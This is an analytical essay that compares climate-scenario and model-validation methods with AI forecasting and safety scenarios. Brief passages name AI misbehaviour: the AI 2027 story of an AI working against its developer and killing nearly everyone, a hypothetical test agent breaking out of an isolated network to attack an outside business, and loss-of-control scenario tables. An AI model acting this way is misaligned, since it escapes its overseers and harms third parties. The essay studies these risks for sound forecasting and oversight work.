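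Climate models take emissions and land use as inputs, so very different societies can share one climate run. Teams built versions of the High scenario on both SSP3, a world of resurgent nationalism, and SSP5, a rich world powered by fossil fuels, and the emissions were similar. Van Vuuren and colleagues preferred SSP3 because its societies would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more useful for studying the damage from climate change.

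### From SRES to CMIP7

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, used four scenarios. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), published in 2000, had 40, based on four storylines. These differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether people put the economy or the environment first. In 2006 the IPCC handed the work over to outside researchers. They picked four emissions paths from the existing literature so that climate modellers could start quickly, and left the storylines for later. They named the paths Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) and numbered each by the radiative forcing it reaches in 2100, so RCP8.5 reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. The five storylines that followed are called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The scenario SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth storyline with enough emissions to reach 8.5 watts per square metre.

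The CMIP7 scenarios have plainer names that describe their emissions. The table gives the final versions, which the organisers released on 1 September 2026. The carbon dioxide figures are net totals for 2024 to 2100. Hausfather used FaIR to calculate the warming relative to 1850–1900, and the brackets show the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Scenario | What happens | CO2 (Gt) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
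|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then a fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then a slower fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts meant to keep warming likely below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
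| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of CO2 from the air | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | The fastest cuts that the writers thought plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The medians span 1.7°C, from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, and the range within the High scenario alone is 1.8°C. How strongly the planet responds therefore matters about as much as which of the seven paths people follow. *Chapter 1* of the IPCC's 2021 report keeps these two uncertainties separate. Research can in principle narrow the uncertainty about the response, but future emissions depend on choices that societies have yet to make. If the IPCC merged the two into a single probability of reaching 3°C, a government could not tell how much of the outcome depended on policy.

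### What the writers assume

Van Vuuren and colleagues include only scenarios they consider plausible, meaning that something like them has a non-negligible chance of happening. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that the future may fall outside their range. About 80 people from different parts of the world advised on the drafts, and anyone could comment during the public reviews. This exposes the judgement to criticism, but it remains subjective.

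Van Vuuren and colleagues also decline to give the scenarios probabilities. Other researchers have published probabilistic emissions forecasts, but these depend on choices of method that much of the field doesn't accept. Medium is a benchmark for the effect of present policies, and leaves out any national target that a government has not yet backed with policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating even this scenario as the most likely future. High and Very Low are meant to be near the limits of plausibility, so they expect people to consider these two less likely than the scenarios in between.

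The scenarios must also leave out any damage from climate change. In High, the world warms by 3.3°C with no effect on harvests, economic growth or energy use. One reason for this rule is that researchers who study damage will later combine the scenarios with the projected climate, and they would count damage twice if the scenarios already included it. Another is that integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage. In reality, warming would harm the economy, and a weaker economy or a frightened government would change emissions. The scenarios omit this feedback, and Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that High is plausible only on the assumption that it is absent.

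### The retirement of SSP5-8.5

When Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the three previous generations through the FaIR climate model, they gave between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming in 2100. CMIP7 has no comparable scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, because they judged that its emissions "have become implausible" given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The lowest scenarios moved up because the old ones had assumed that emissions would start falling in 2020, and they did not.

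RCP8.5 dates from 2011, after a decade in which global emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50% (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). It represented roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, so it was never the expected outcome, but many researchers called it "business as usual". According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, its designers had warned against subtracting a low RCP from RCP8.5 to estimate the effect of climate policy, because the four RCPs came from models with different assumptions about society and technology.

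As late as 2020, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, by Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, defended the scenario because its total emissions were within 1% of the historical total. But a cumulative total is slow to reflect changes in annual emissions, which had already flattened and over the past decade have stayed closer to RCP4.5.

The retirement became a political story in May 2026, when Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC had made no such admission and doesn't write the scenarios.

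A more serious criticism came from Roger Pielke Jr., who has argued for years that the field relies on extreme scenarios. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, welcomed the new set but objected to the explanation for it. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he argues that the scenario was implausible from the day it appeared. He compares the official account to a father who extrapolates a teenager's growth spurt to a height of nine feet, feeds the boy well, and takes credit when he stops at six foot two. According to Pielke, the designers of RCP8.5 fixed the forcing first and left modellers to find a society that would produce it. That society had to burn about five times the world's proven coal reserves and replace oil with liquid fuel made from coal, while progress in solar power slowed after decades of falling costs. Pielke says that tens of thousands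 of papers used the extreme scenarios, and that research and regulation now stand on "a foundation of sand".

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster concede that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome and that researchers misused it, as two of them had argued in 2020. But they maintain that the outlook has improved. Published scenarios without climate policy averaged about 3.5°C of warming, which they consider a much better guide than RCP8.5 to where the world was heading. On that basis, they credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the present course, and attribute the rest to a starting point that was too high. They also dispute that solar power would have become cheap anyway, because government research, German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment all helped lower its cost.

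Both sides agree that RCP8.5 was unlikely. They disagree about whether it was implausible in 2011, and later emissions can't settle that because, as Pielke himself says, a scenario's plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when it was written. He has a good case on coal reserves, which people could have checked at the time. His case is weaker on solar power, where the long decline in costs depended partly on policies that governments might not have continued. There is no agreed test of plausibility, and Pielke is right that this is a standing weakness. Judgements of plausibility can change substantially. In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke reports that fossil-fuel emissions to 2100 in the final High scenario were 3,438 GtCO2, down from 4,349 in the illustrative version of April.

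### Why the climate model survives

Climate modeller Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, replies in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that the update is routine. Each new set of scenarios has to connect to observed emissions, and the date where they connect has moved from 1984 for the earliest scenarios to 2023 for the newest. Modellers mostly need a low, a middle and a high emissions path, and it makes little difference to them why people emitted the carbon.

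Warming rises in a straight line with emissions, by 0.45°C for every 1,000 GtCO2. SSP5-8.5 emits about 7,600 GtCO2 between 2024 and 2100, which gives 3.4°C of further warming. The High scenario emits half as much, which gives half the warming. The scenario writers abandoned the larger emissions figure because of what they learned about coal, solar panels and governments, not about how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, so they had no reason to change the 0.45°C estimate. To discredit that estimate, a critic would have to show that the planet warmed by a different amount than it implies for the emissions that actually occurred.

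High-emissions runs can be useful even when nobody expects those emissions. To describe a world that is 4°C warmer, the IPCC averaged model results from the time each model reached 4°C, and only SSP5-8.5 took enough models that far. Schmidt also cites a study in which no ice-sheet model melted Greenland as fast as observed, even under RCP8.5. He argues that if ice-sheet models respond too weakly, driving them with an exaggerated scenario may produce a more realistic result. This defence is rather uncomfortable because it relies on two errors cancelling out, but it does show that an unlikely scenario can be informative. In a comment on Schmidt's article, Pielke agreed that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses.

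Even with this separation, a poor choice of scenario can undermine some studies. An estimate of crop losses at 4°C can still be valid because it is conditional, but a paper that forecast those losses for a city by 2090 under "business as usual" made a prediction that depends directly on the choice of scenario. Schmidt complains that consultants and banks have used climate projections as though they were predictions. He also thinks a decade between updates is far too long.

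### Scenario sets for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, or CFG, is a European think tank that studies emerging technology. Its five scenarios for advanced AI, published in 2025, come closer than most to the climate method. CFG began with 25 factors that might affect policy decisions and cut them to nine that seemed fairly independent of one another. Each of the nine is either true or false:

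- AI agents do useful multi-step office work
- AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold
- guardrails prevent large-scale misuse
- a method exists that keeps AI aligned with its developer's goals beyond the point where people can check it
- the leading US developer is less than a year ahead of China's
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others
- powerful models are available for anyone to download
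- the US and China are in a government-led race for strategic advantage
- at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict development by a binding agreement

Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest by similarity and wrote up the most important groups. It names four rules for removing combinations, which would leave 210 if they apply to the full list. Some rules remove contradictions, such as an American company being a year ahead of everyone but less than a year ahead of China. Others remove combinations that are less useful to consider. CFG says it left out futures in which downloadable models are powerful but nobody misuses them on a large scale because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. This is a reasonable way to help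 a government prepare, but it means readers can't infer that misuse is probable from how many of CFG's scenarios include it.

Most of the nine factors are drivers, such as the size of the American lead or the existence of a treaty. Automated research is harder to classify because it depends on what AI can do. The alignment and guardrail factors are findings about safety that CFG supplies as inputs. Setting alignment to "true" assumes that somebody has found a method that works on systems people can no longer check. The scenarios therefore can't tell a scientist whether such a method works, because CFG has already assumed the answer. CFG never intended them to do so, and says in its account that they are not predictions.

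Low is also designed around an outcome, keeping warming likely below 2°C, but that target only guides the choice of emissions. Climate models then calculate the warming from those emissions, independently of the target. Some of the runs behind Low's 1.3°C to 2.7°C range therefore exceed 2°C. CFG has no second model for testing whether a particular alignment method would fail.

The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 uses a simpler set of scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the four scenarios, AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They vary the response, which is how capable AI becomes. Shortages of data or energy might explain a slowdown, and AI that speeds up its own development might explain an acceleration, but the scenarios don't set these drivers separately so that they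 could be run through a model. Safety is neither an input nor a result, so the same capability in 2030 could come with strong safeguards or none. The set can help a government check whether it is ready for each pace of progress, much as a city might plan for 2°C and 4°C of warming without asking which emissions would lead there.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one story with two endings. A fictional American company builds AI systems that speed up its own research, while China tries to catch up. The company finds evidence that its best system is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control. Computing power, rivalry and the decision to slow down are the drivers, and research speed and the AI's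 behaviour are the response.

Safety is therefore an outcome in *AI 2027*, as it must be for the scenario to support a verdict on safety. Forecasting models informed some of the story's dates, and a later section compares its early forecasts with events. After a good deal of research, the writers judged that the slower company would keep control, but they did not calculate this with a model. Someone could rerun the timeline with half as many chips and get later dates, but there is no model to rerun for the ending. This is a serious difference from SSP5-8.5, whose physics could still be right if its emissions were wrong. If the drivers in an AI story turn out wrong, no separate model supports its claim about safety.

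### AI that changes its own drivers

In climate science, the driver and the response are never completely separate. CMIP7 climate models now calculate the carbon dioxide concentration themselves, so warming can affect it, but they still omit the effect of climate damage on emissions. This omission is tolerable because other researchers can study the damage afterwards and because energy systems take decades to change.

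A similar cut would do much more harm to an AI scenario. Suppose that human researchers would need five years to get from today's systems to some higher level, and that each year's worth of progress makes AI good enough to double the speed of research. The five stages then take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and 3 weeks, for a total of just over 1.9 years. If each stage speeds up research by only 10%, the total is about 4.2 years. In the first case, a scenario that stated the pace of progress for each of the next five years would contradict itself, because by the second year its AI systems would be making research go faster than it had assumed.

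The speed-up could be smaller still, since AI might write code quickly and then wait for experiments to finish. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. Anyone who builds such a model has to estimate which parts of research will hold up the rest, and those parts may change as the AI improves.

The remedy is to move the pace of research out of the scenario and into the model, as CMIP7 did with carbon dioxide. The model would then calculate the pace from more basic drivers. The AI Futures Project already does something like this for its dates. The scenario would keep the drivers that people can decide, such as how many chips they build and whether they allow AI to work on its successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait is another such driver, and a scenario can include a rule like it without first guessing how fast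 AI research will become.

Moving the feedback loop into the model still leaves a safety problem. If AI systems help to design the next generation, their behaviour influences how that generation behaves, and each step could correct or amplify a small fault. Computing power and research speed have units, but nobody has measured the rate at which one generation passes its goals to the next.

### Forecasts that change the race

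Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. Many climate scenarios that meet ambitious targets rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that do not yet exist at scale. According to *Scenarios*, critics argue that including these technologies in so many models made them look inevitable and helped governments believe gradual cuts would be enough. The new set still has this problem, since its Low-to-Negative scenario removes 2,360 GtCO2 by 2150, roughly 60 years of present emissions.

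AI forecasts reach the people they describe much faster than climate projections do. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a story in which the White House plays a leading part. Two years earlier, Altman had written that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing, but the mechanism is believable. A warning that AI will soon be powerful can prompt ambitious companies to hurry as well as cautious governments to prepare.

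Publishing a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can change the arrival date. Suppose it would arrive in 2034 if nobody published a forecast, and investors currently expect it in 2036. Suppose also that for each year a credible forecast is earlier than they expect, they invest enough extra money to bring the arrival forward by six months. A forecast of 2034 would then be wrong, because the extra money would bring superintelligence in 2033, while a forecast of 2032 would be right, because it would bring the arrival forward by two years. If an early forecast instead frightened governments into slowing development, it would delay the arrival. Forecasters could allow for these effects only if they knew in advance how their audience would react.

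Publishing a conditional forecast is less likely to make it false. Suppose a report states, "If ten companies race with these safeguards, the chance of catastrophe is 5%." If the companies read this and agree to slow down, the statement is no less true, because it only covers the case where they race. Climate projections are almost fully protected in this way, because carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way whatever people have published about it. AI forecasts may be less protected. Language models learn from public text, and some researchers suspect that stories about treacherous AI could teach a model to behave like the AI in the stories. If so, publishing a scenario could change how AI behaves under given conditions, as well as the conditions themselves.

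### A minimal set for superintelligence

A usable set of scenarios would need at least five drivers. Computing power determines how large a system developers can train. Research automation covers how far they may use AI to build its successors. The number of developers affects the pressure to hurry and how many places something can go wrong. Safeguards are the measures people take to keep a system under control. Design type matters because evidence about one kind of system, such as a language model that reasons in readable text, may not apply to another whose reasoning nobody can read.

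A scenario has to describe safeguards in terms of actions, such as who tests the system, who can halt training and what the AI may connect to. A scenario that just lists "effective safeguards" repeats CFG's shortcut and assumes the result. Including pairs of scenarios that differ in only one driver also helps. The CMIP7 markers don't provide such pairs because they come from different models. Schmidt would like climate modellers to run more of these comparisons.

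Here is one possible set. Scher and colleagues proposed the ceiling in the first row, and the other settings are only illustrations.

| Scenario | Computing power | AI used to build AI | Leading developers | Safeguards | Design | Chance of lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned | None above the ceiling | States inspect chips and data centres | Present-day models | No model |
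| Paced | Half the recent growth rate | Allowed after outside testing | Three, sharing test results | Outside testers can halt training | Readable reasoning | No model |
| Race | Recent growth rate | Unrestricted | Ten, in several countries | Each company tests its own systems | Readable reasoning | No model |
| Guarded race | As Race | As Race | As Race | Outside testers can halt training | As Race | No model |
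| Opaque race | As Race | As Race | As Race | As Race | Unreadable reasoning | No model |

Other columns would be easier to fill. GATE could provide rough growth and wage figures for some of these rows, and the AI Futures model could provide dates.

A safety verdict depends on the last column. Comparing Race with Guarded race should show how much outside testers reduce the danger, and comparing it with Opaque race should show how much readable reasoning matters. Many researchers would guess the direction of both effects, but to say that a row falls below the permitted probability p, they would also need the size, which no current model can calculate from the drivers in the table.

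## Testing the model against what has been observed

If somebody built a model that could fill in that last column, scientists would need a reason to believe its numbers, most obviously a record of accurate predictions. Climate scientists can compare projections published more than fifty years ago with the temperatures that followed. AI researchers have a much shorter record, mostly about what systems can do rather than whether people can control them.

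### What agreement with observations can establish

In the early 1990s, US agencies were using computer models to judge whether a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada could hold radioactive waste safely. Some modellers called such models "verified" or "validated". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true.

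Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, everything that could affect the result is already written down. In an open system, something left out can always interfere. They give the example of a writer who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. When it rains, a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere, but it didn't allow for this. On another day the visitor finds the writer at work and concludes that it must be raining, but the sun is out and the writer is working because the paper is urgent.

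A model based on sound theory may fail to match the data because an input is wrong, and a model may match the data only because two errors cancel out. Several different models can also fit the same data equally well.

Modellers may also have adjusted a model until it fitted the record. They commonly set the constants using one part of the record and check the model against the rest. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the check usually goes badly and the modellers adjust the constants again, so the second part of the record is used for tuning too. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". As an example of where this can lead, they cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists went back to groundwater models that had matched past data. The review found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately, because some modellers had misunderstood the system and others had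 not foreseen changes in the conditions that drove it.

A model can still be confirmed, but only by degrees. Its support grows as it matches more observations, and more varied ones, but never amounts to proof. Oreskes and colleagues thought the same was probably true of many models in economics, biology and artificial intelligence.

The philosopher Wendy Parker agrees that proof is unavailable, but thinks evaluators should not aim to confirm a model as a whole either. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she points out that modellers usually know from the start that parts of their model are false, because they simplified it on purpose. People who treat a good result as support for the whole model may trust other results that the simplifications have distorted. She would have evaluators test the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a stated purpose, meaning that a given kind of user, following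 a given method in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose with it.

A model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes, may be adequate for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who want to know whether water will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours, in a climate like today's. That doesn't make it adequate for planning sea walls in a much warmer climate. Evaluators can sometimes reject a model before running it. For example, a climate model that represents the ocean as a motionless slab can't simulate how ocean currents will change, however well it reproduces past temperatures.

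Parker distinguishes direct tests, which try a model on a sample of the cases of interest, from indirect ones. For example, scientists can test a model of how radioactive material would drift from a leaking reactor without waiting for a leak, by trying it on other materials in other places. But success over flat ground would be weak evidence about a reactor among hills. Climate projections for 2100 also depend on indirect tests. Parker had already warned in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that judging models this way makes evaluation much more complicated.

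Parker's view is the more useful of the two for making decisions because it tells evaluators what to check. But Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated a problem with it. When scientists working on Yucca Mountain proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. The same problem would arise with superintelligence. A model might be adequate for showing that the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but Scher and colleagues would still call that risk unacceptable.

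### Seventeen old projections

Climate modellers often test a model with a hindcast, a run over a past period whose outcome they already know, but they may have used the same period to tune the model. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing old projections only with temperatures measured after publication, which the modellers could not have used for tuning.

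"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compares observed warming with 14 projections from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, plus one from each of the first three IPCC reports. Each comparison runs to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. The main count leaves out the IPCC's 2007 projection because ten years was too short to separate the warming from natural variation.

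A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly or because the modeller fed it the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues therefore compared the projections with observations twice. They first compared the rate of warming over time. Then they compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing, which they expressed as

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing they used for doubled carbon dioxide. The result is roughly the warming that would have occurred by the time carbon dioxide doubled, if it rose gradually.

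When the researchers compared temperatures alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool. When they also allowed for errors in the forcing, 14 were consistent. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero, so projections with larger uncertainties passed more easily.

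Correcting the forcing did not improve every projection. The researchers also gave each one a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. The average score was 0.69 on both comparisons. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature over time but only 0.41 for temperature per unit of forcing. Like several others from that decade, it left out the ocean's delaying effect on surface warming, which made the response too strong. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors largely cancelled in the first comparison, as Oreskes and colleagues had warned could happen, and showed up only in the second.

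### Hansen's 1988 projection

A well-known inaccurate projection by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen illustrates the method. In 1988 he published three scenarios, and the projection featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress that year. Scenario A had high emissions, C had drastic cuts, and B fell in between. Hansen called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". It overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%, and critics have cited it as evidence that climate models exaggerate warming.

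But the forcing in Scenario B also rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, the family of gases that includes the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. A rough division separates the two errors:

1.54/1.27 = 1.21

For each unit of forcing, the model warmed about 21% too much. Part of this excess arises because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the observational records use water temperature at the sea surface, which has warmed more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate the effect on the modelled trend at about 7%, which reduces the excess to about 13% (1.21 × 0.93 ≈ 1.13). Given the uncertainty in the observations, they judged the model's response consistent with the record. Wrong inputs account for about half of the original error.

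The method suits periods in which forcing rises fairly steadily, so it does not work well for Scenario C, where forcing stays nearly flat after 2000. A planet that is out of energy balance keeps warming for a while after forcing stops rising, and dividing that warming by a small change in forcing makes the response look too strong. Scenario C therefore failed the second comparison, even though the same model passed it under Scenarios A and B.

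The four researchers work in the field themselves, and one of them, Schmidt, directs the NASA institute whose model Hansen used. But they published their data and code, so anyone who suspects them of leniency can repeat the calculation.

### Where climate models miss the record

Global average temperature is relatively easy for models to reproduce because averaging smooths out local errors. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce a much wider range of observed changes. Models do well on global temperature, the rise in atmospheric water vapour and the growing probability of marine heatwaves. For other changes, they get the direction right but not the size. Most simulations, for example, warm the lower atmosphere over the tropics too much.

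Models get the direction of some trends wrong. The temperature difference across the tropical Pacific has grown in recent decades, while most model runs show it shrinking. Models also fail to reproduce the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951, which has affected rainfall in Europe. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, summarizes the review in *Confronting climate models with observations*, which also lists the Southern Ocean as a weak spot. A model can therefore be adequate for projecting the planet's average temperature but not for projecting how winter rain will change in a European city.

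Simpson and colleagues list reasons why a sound model might not match observations, including natural variation, errors in the forcing that modellers supplied and faults in the observations. Models once seemed to disagree with the record on how far the tropical belt had widened, but the disagreement disappeared when researchers used better data and allowed for natural variation. A model can also match observations for the wrong reason. In the fifth round of CMIP, the only simulations that lost as much Arctic sea ice as the real world were ones that warmed the planet too much.

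The mismatch between models and observations that most worries climate scientists at present may be in the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the Sun and the energy leaving the Earth. Satellite measurements show the imbalance rising quickly. Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues put it at almost double what climate models had predicted, according to a 2025 report in Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

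*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026), a newer study of 239 runs of 30 CMIP6 models, complicates that picture. Even the record imbalance of 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023 fell within the range of those runs. Thirteen of the 30 models gave about the right average imbalance for 2001 to 2025, but only 10 matched its rate of growth, and two had it shrinking. Over the longer period from 1985, 22 disagreed with the observed trend. The models as a group overestimated the imbalance at the start of the satellite period and underestimated it at the end, which helped to make their averages look right.

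Some climate models don't conserve energy perfectly and can show an energy imbalance of several watts per square metre in simulations of a steady pre-industrial climate, where it should be close to zero. Bimpiri and colleagues subtract this false imbalance before making comparisons. The satellites' uncorrected readings are also off by several watts per square metre, so scientists adjust them to agree with measurements of ocean heat. The trend is more certain than the absolute level, and most models get the trend wrong.

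Whether the fault lies in the models' inputs or in their response affects how much warming to expect. Air pollution has been falling, and if modellers underestimated how much cooling it had provided, the forcing they put into the models was wrong but the response could still be right. If the models' clouds react too weakly to warming, the response is wrong and the planet may warm more than they project. Natural variation may also contribute. In March 2026, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth’s Energy Imbalance Growing?*, 44 researchers met to check the trend and look for its causes. The comparison by Bimpiri and colleagues favours models with a climate sensitivity between 3°C and 5°C, the upper part of the IPCC's range of 2°C to 5°C.

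All of these tests concern CMIP6 or earlier models. The CMIP6 runs use observed forcing through 2014 and a scenario after that, so comparing them with the last decade of observations is already partly a test of projections. The CMIP7 runs will use observed forcing for longer, but modellers will also have had more years of temperature data to tune the models to.

### The forecasting record for AI

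AI researchers have published many forecasts, but very few have reached the date when they can be checked. Most of the prominent ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. People generally agree that AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score a forecast of when it will. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed.

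Surveys of researchers give little reason for confidence in predictions about AI. In a 2023 survey, the median predicted date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap between the two dates by the time needed to put a technology to use. They also report that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to 15 years, a variation that reviewers would not accept in a climate model's projected date for 2°C of warming.

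The observations available for AI are also poorer than those for climate. Researchers introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020 and meant it to stay difficult. GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and the exam soon stopped separating the best models. Some of the apparent progress may be memorization. When researchers hid one of the possible answers to an MMLU question, GPT-4 reproduced the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions were in its training data.

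Developers' own reports also need checking. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public ranking, but the version it released was substantially different. Sarma and colleagues report that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers do. Even honest users can misjudge AI tools. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is no guide to what current systems can do, but it is a good reason to rely on measurements rather than impressions.

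Independent checking is rarer still. Sarma and colleagues find that influential forecasting models usually come from one team or one person, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or vary the assumptions. Such checks can reveal mistakes, as when the Chinchilla scaling law was corrected two years after publication. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to the early days of climate projection. The comparison fairly describes how few people work on AI forecasting, but climate modellers in 1970 already had laboratory physics to build on.

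### Separating inputs from response in an AI forecast

It is becoming possible to check a few forecasts against events. The main dates in *AI 2027* have not yet come, but Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. They regard this as a healthy sign, and it is better than defending an old date. However, the revision does not measure the accuracy of his forecasting, because nobody could yet score either the old estimate or the new one.

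METR's trend allows a harder test. In early 2025 its researchers found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, that pace gives

214 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 520 minutes

or nearly nine hours, by May 2026. METR's figure that month for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, or 960 minutes. The old trend was too slow by a factor of at least 1.8, although the measurement was at the limit of what METR's tasks can support.

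The next step in testing Hansen's projection was to divide the warming by the forcing. METR's trend relates the time horizon only to dates, so the same step requires adding a driver, such as computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster had assumed that the time horizon would double every seven months, as in METR's trend, and that the computing power behind the leading models would quadruple every year. In nine months, computing power would double 1.5 times and the time horizon would double 9/7, or 1.29, times. The forecaster's implied response is therefore 1.29/1.5, or 0.86 doublings of time horizon for each doubling of computing power.

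The time horizon doubled at least 2.16 times in those nine months. If computing power grew 2.8-fold, as expected, the true response was at least 1.44 and the forecaster had badly misjudged how AI responds to computing. If computing power instead grew 5.8-fold, a response of 0.86 would explain the whole result, and the forecaster was wrong only about computing power. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of what would happen if a government capped computing power. Progress would slow in both cases, but from the same starting point the time horizon would grow much faster in the first.

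Choosing between them requires knowing the actual inputs. Hausfather and colleagues could use published estimates of the forcing, with uncertainties. Much of the corresponding information about AI, especially how much it now speeds up AI research, belongs to the companies that build it. Sarma and colleagues call for ways to share that information with regulators or independent evaluators.

Climate scientists measure the effects of methane, carbon dioxide and pollution in watts per square metre, so they can add the warming from the two gases and subtract the cooling from pollution. AI researchers would like to combine chips, data and better training methods in a similar way, and GATE attempts this with "effective computing power". But researchers usually estimate how much better methods contribute from the improvement in AI performance, so using that estimate to explain the same improvement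 is not a test.

Nine months is also a very short record. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest sensible period for comparing warming trends. AI changes faster than the climate, so a shorter record may be enough, but one model's results on one set of tasks can't show whether the faster pace will last.

### Scoring predictions of safety

None of these forecasts concerns safety, so in Parker's terms even an excellent record would be evidence of their adequacy for another purpose. A forecaster who predicts exam scores very well has not shown any ability to predict whether a system will obey an instruction to stop.

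A track record on safety would consist of statements made before a system was built or released. Each statement would have to specify all five terms of the safety condition, and someone independent of the developer would later record what happened. A statement such as "We believe this model is safe to release" doesn't qualify. If harm follows, the developer can say that the risk was always small but never zero, and nobody can show otherwise.

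A series of numerical predictions is much harder to explain away. Suppose a developer releases 20 systems and gives each a 1% chance of a serious failure within a year. One failure would be unlucky but not surprising. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more is about one in a thousand, so three failures would be strong evidence that the developer's estimates were too low.

Hausfather's distinction also helps in reading incident reports. Suppose a company tests an AI agent on a network it believes is cut off from the internet, and the agent attacks an outside business. If an engineer left a connection open by mistake, the stated safeguards were never in place, and the company was wrong about an input. If the network was isolated exactly as described and the agent found a way through, the company was wrong about the response. An investigator needs the original assessment,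 the actual set-up and a log of the agent's actions to tell which happened, because the incident alone shows only that the combination failed.

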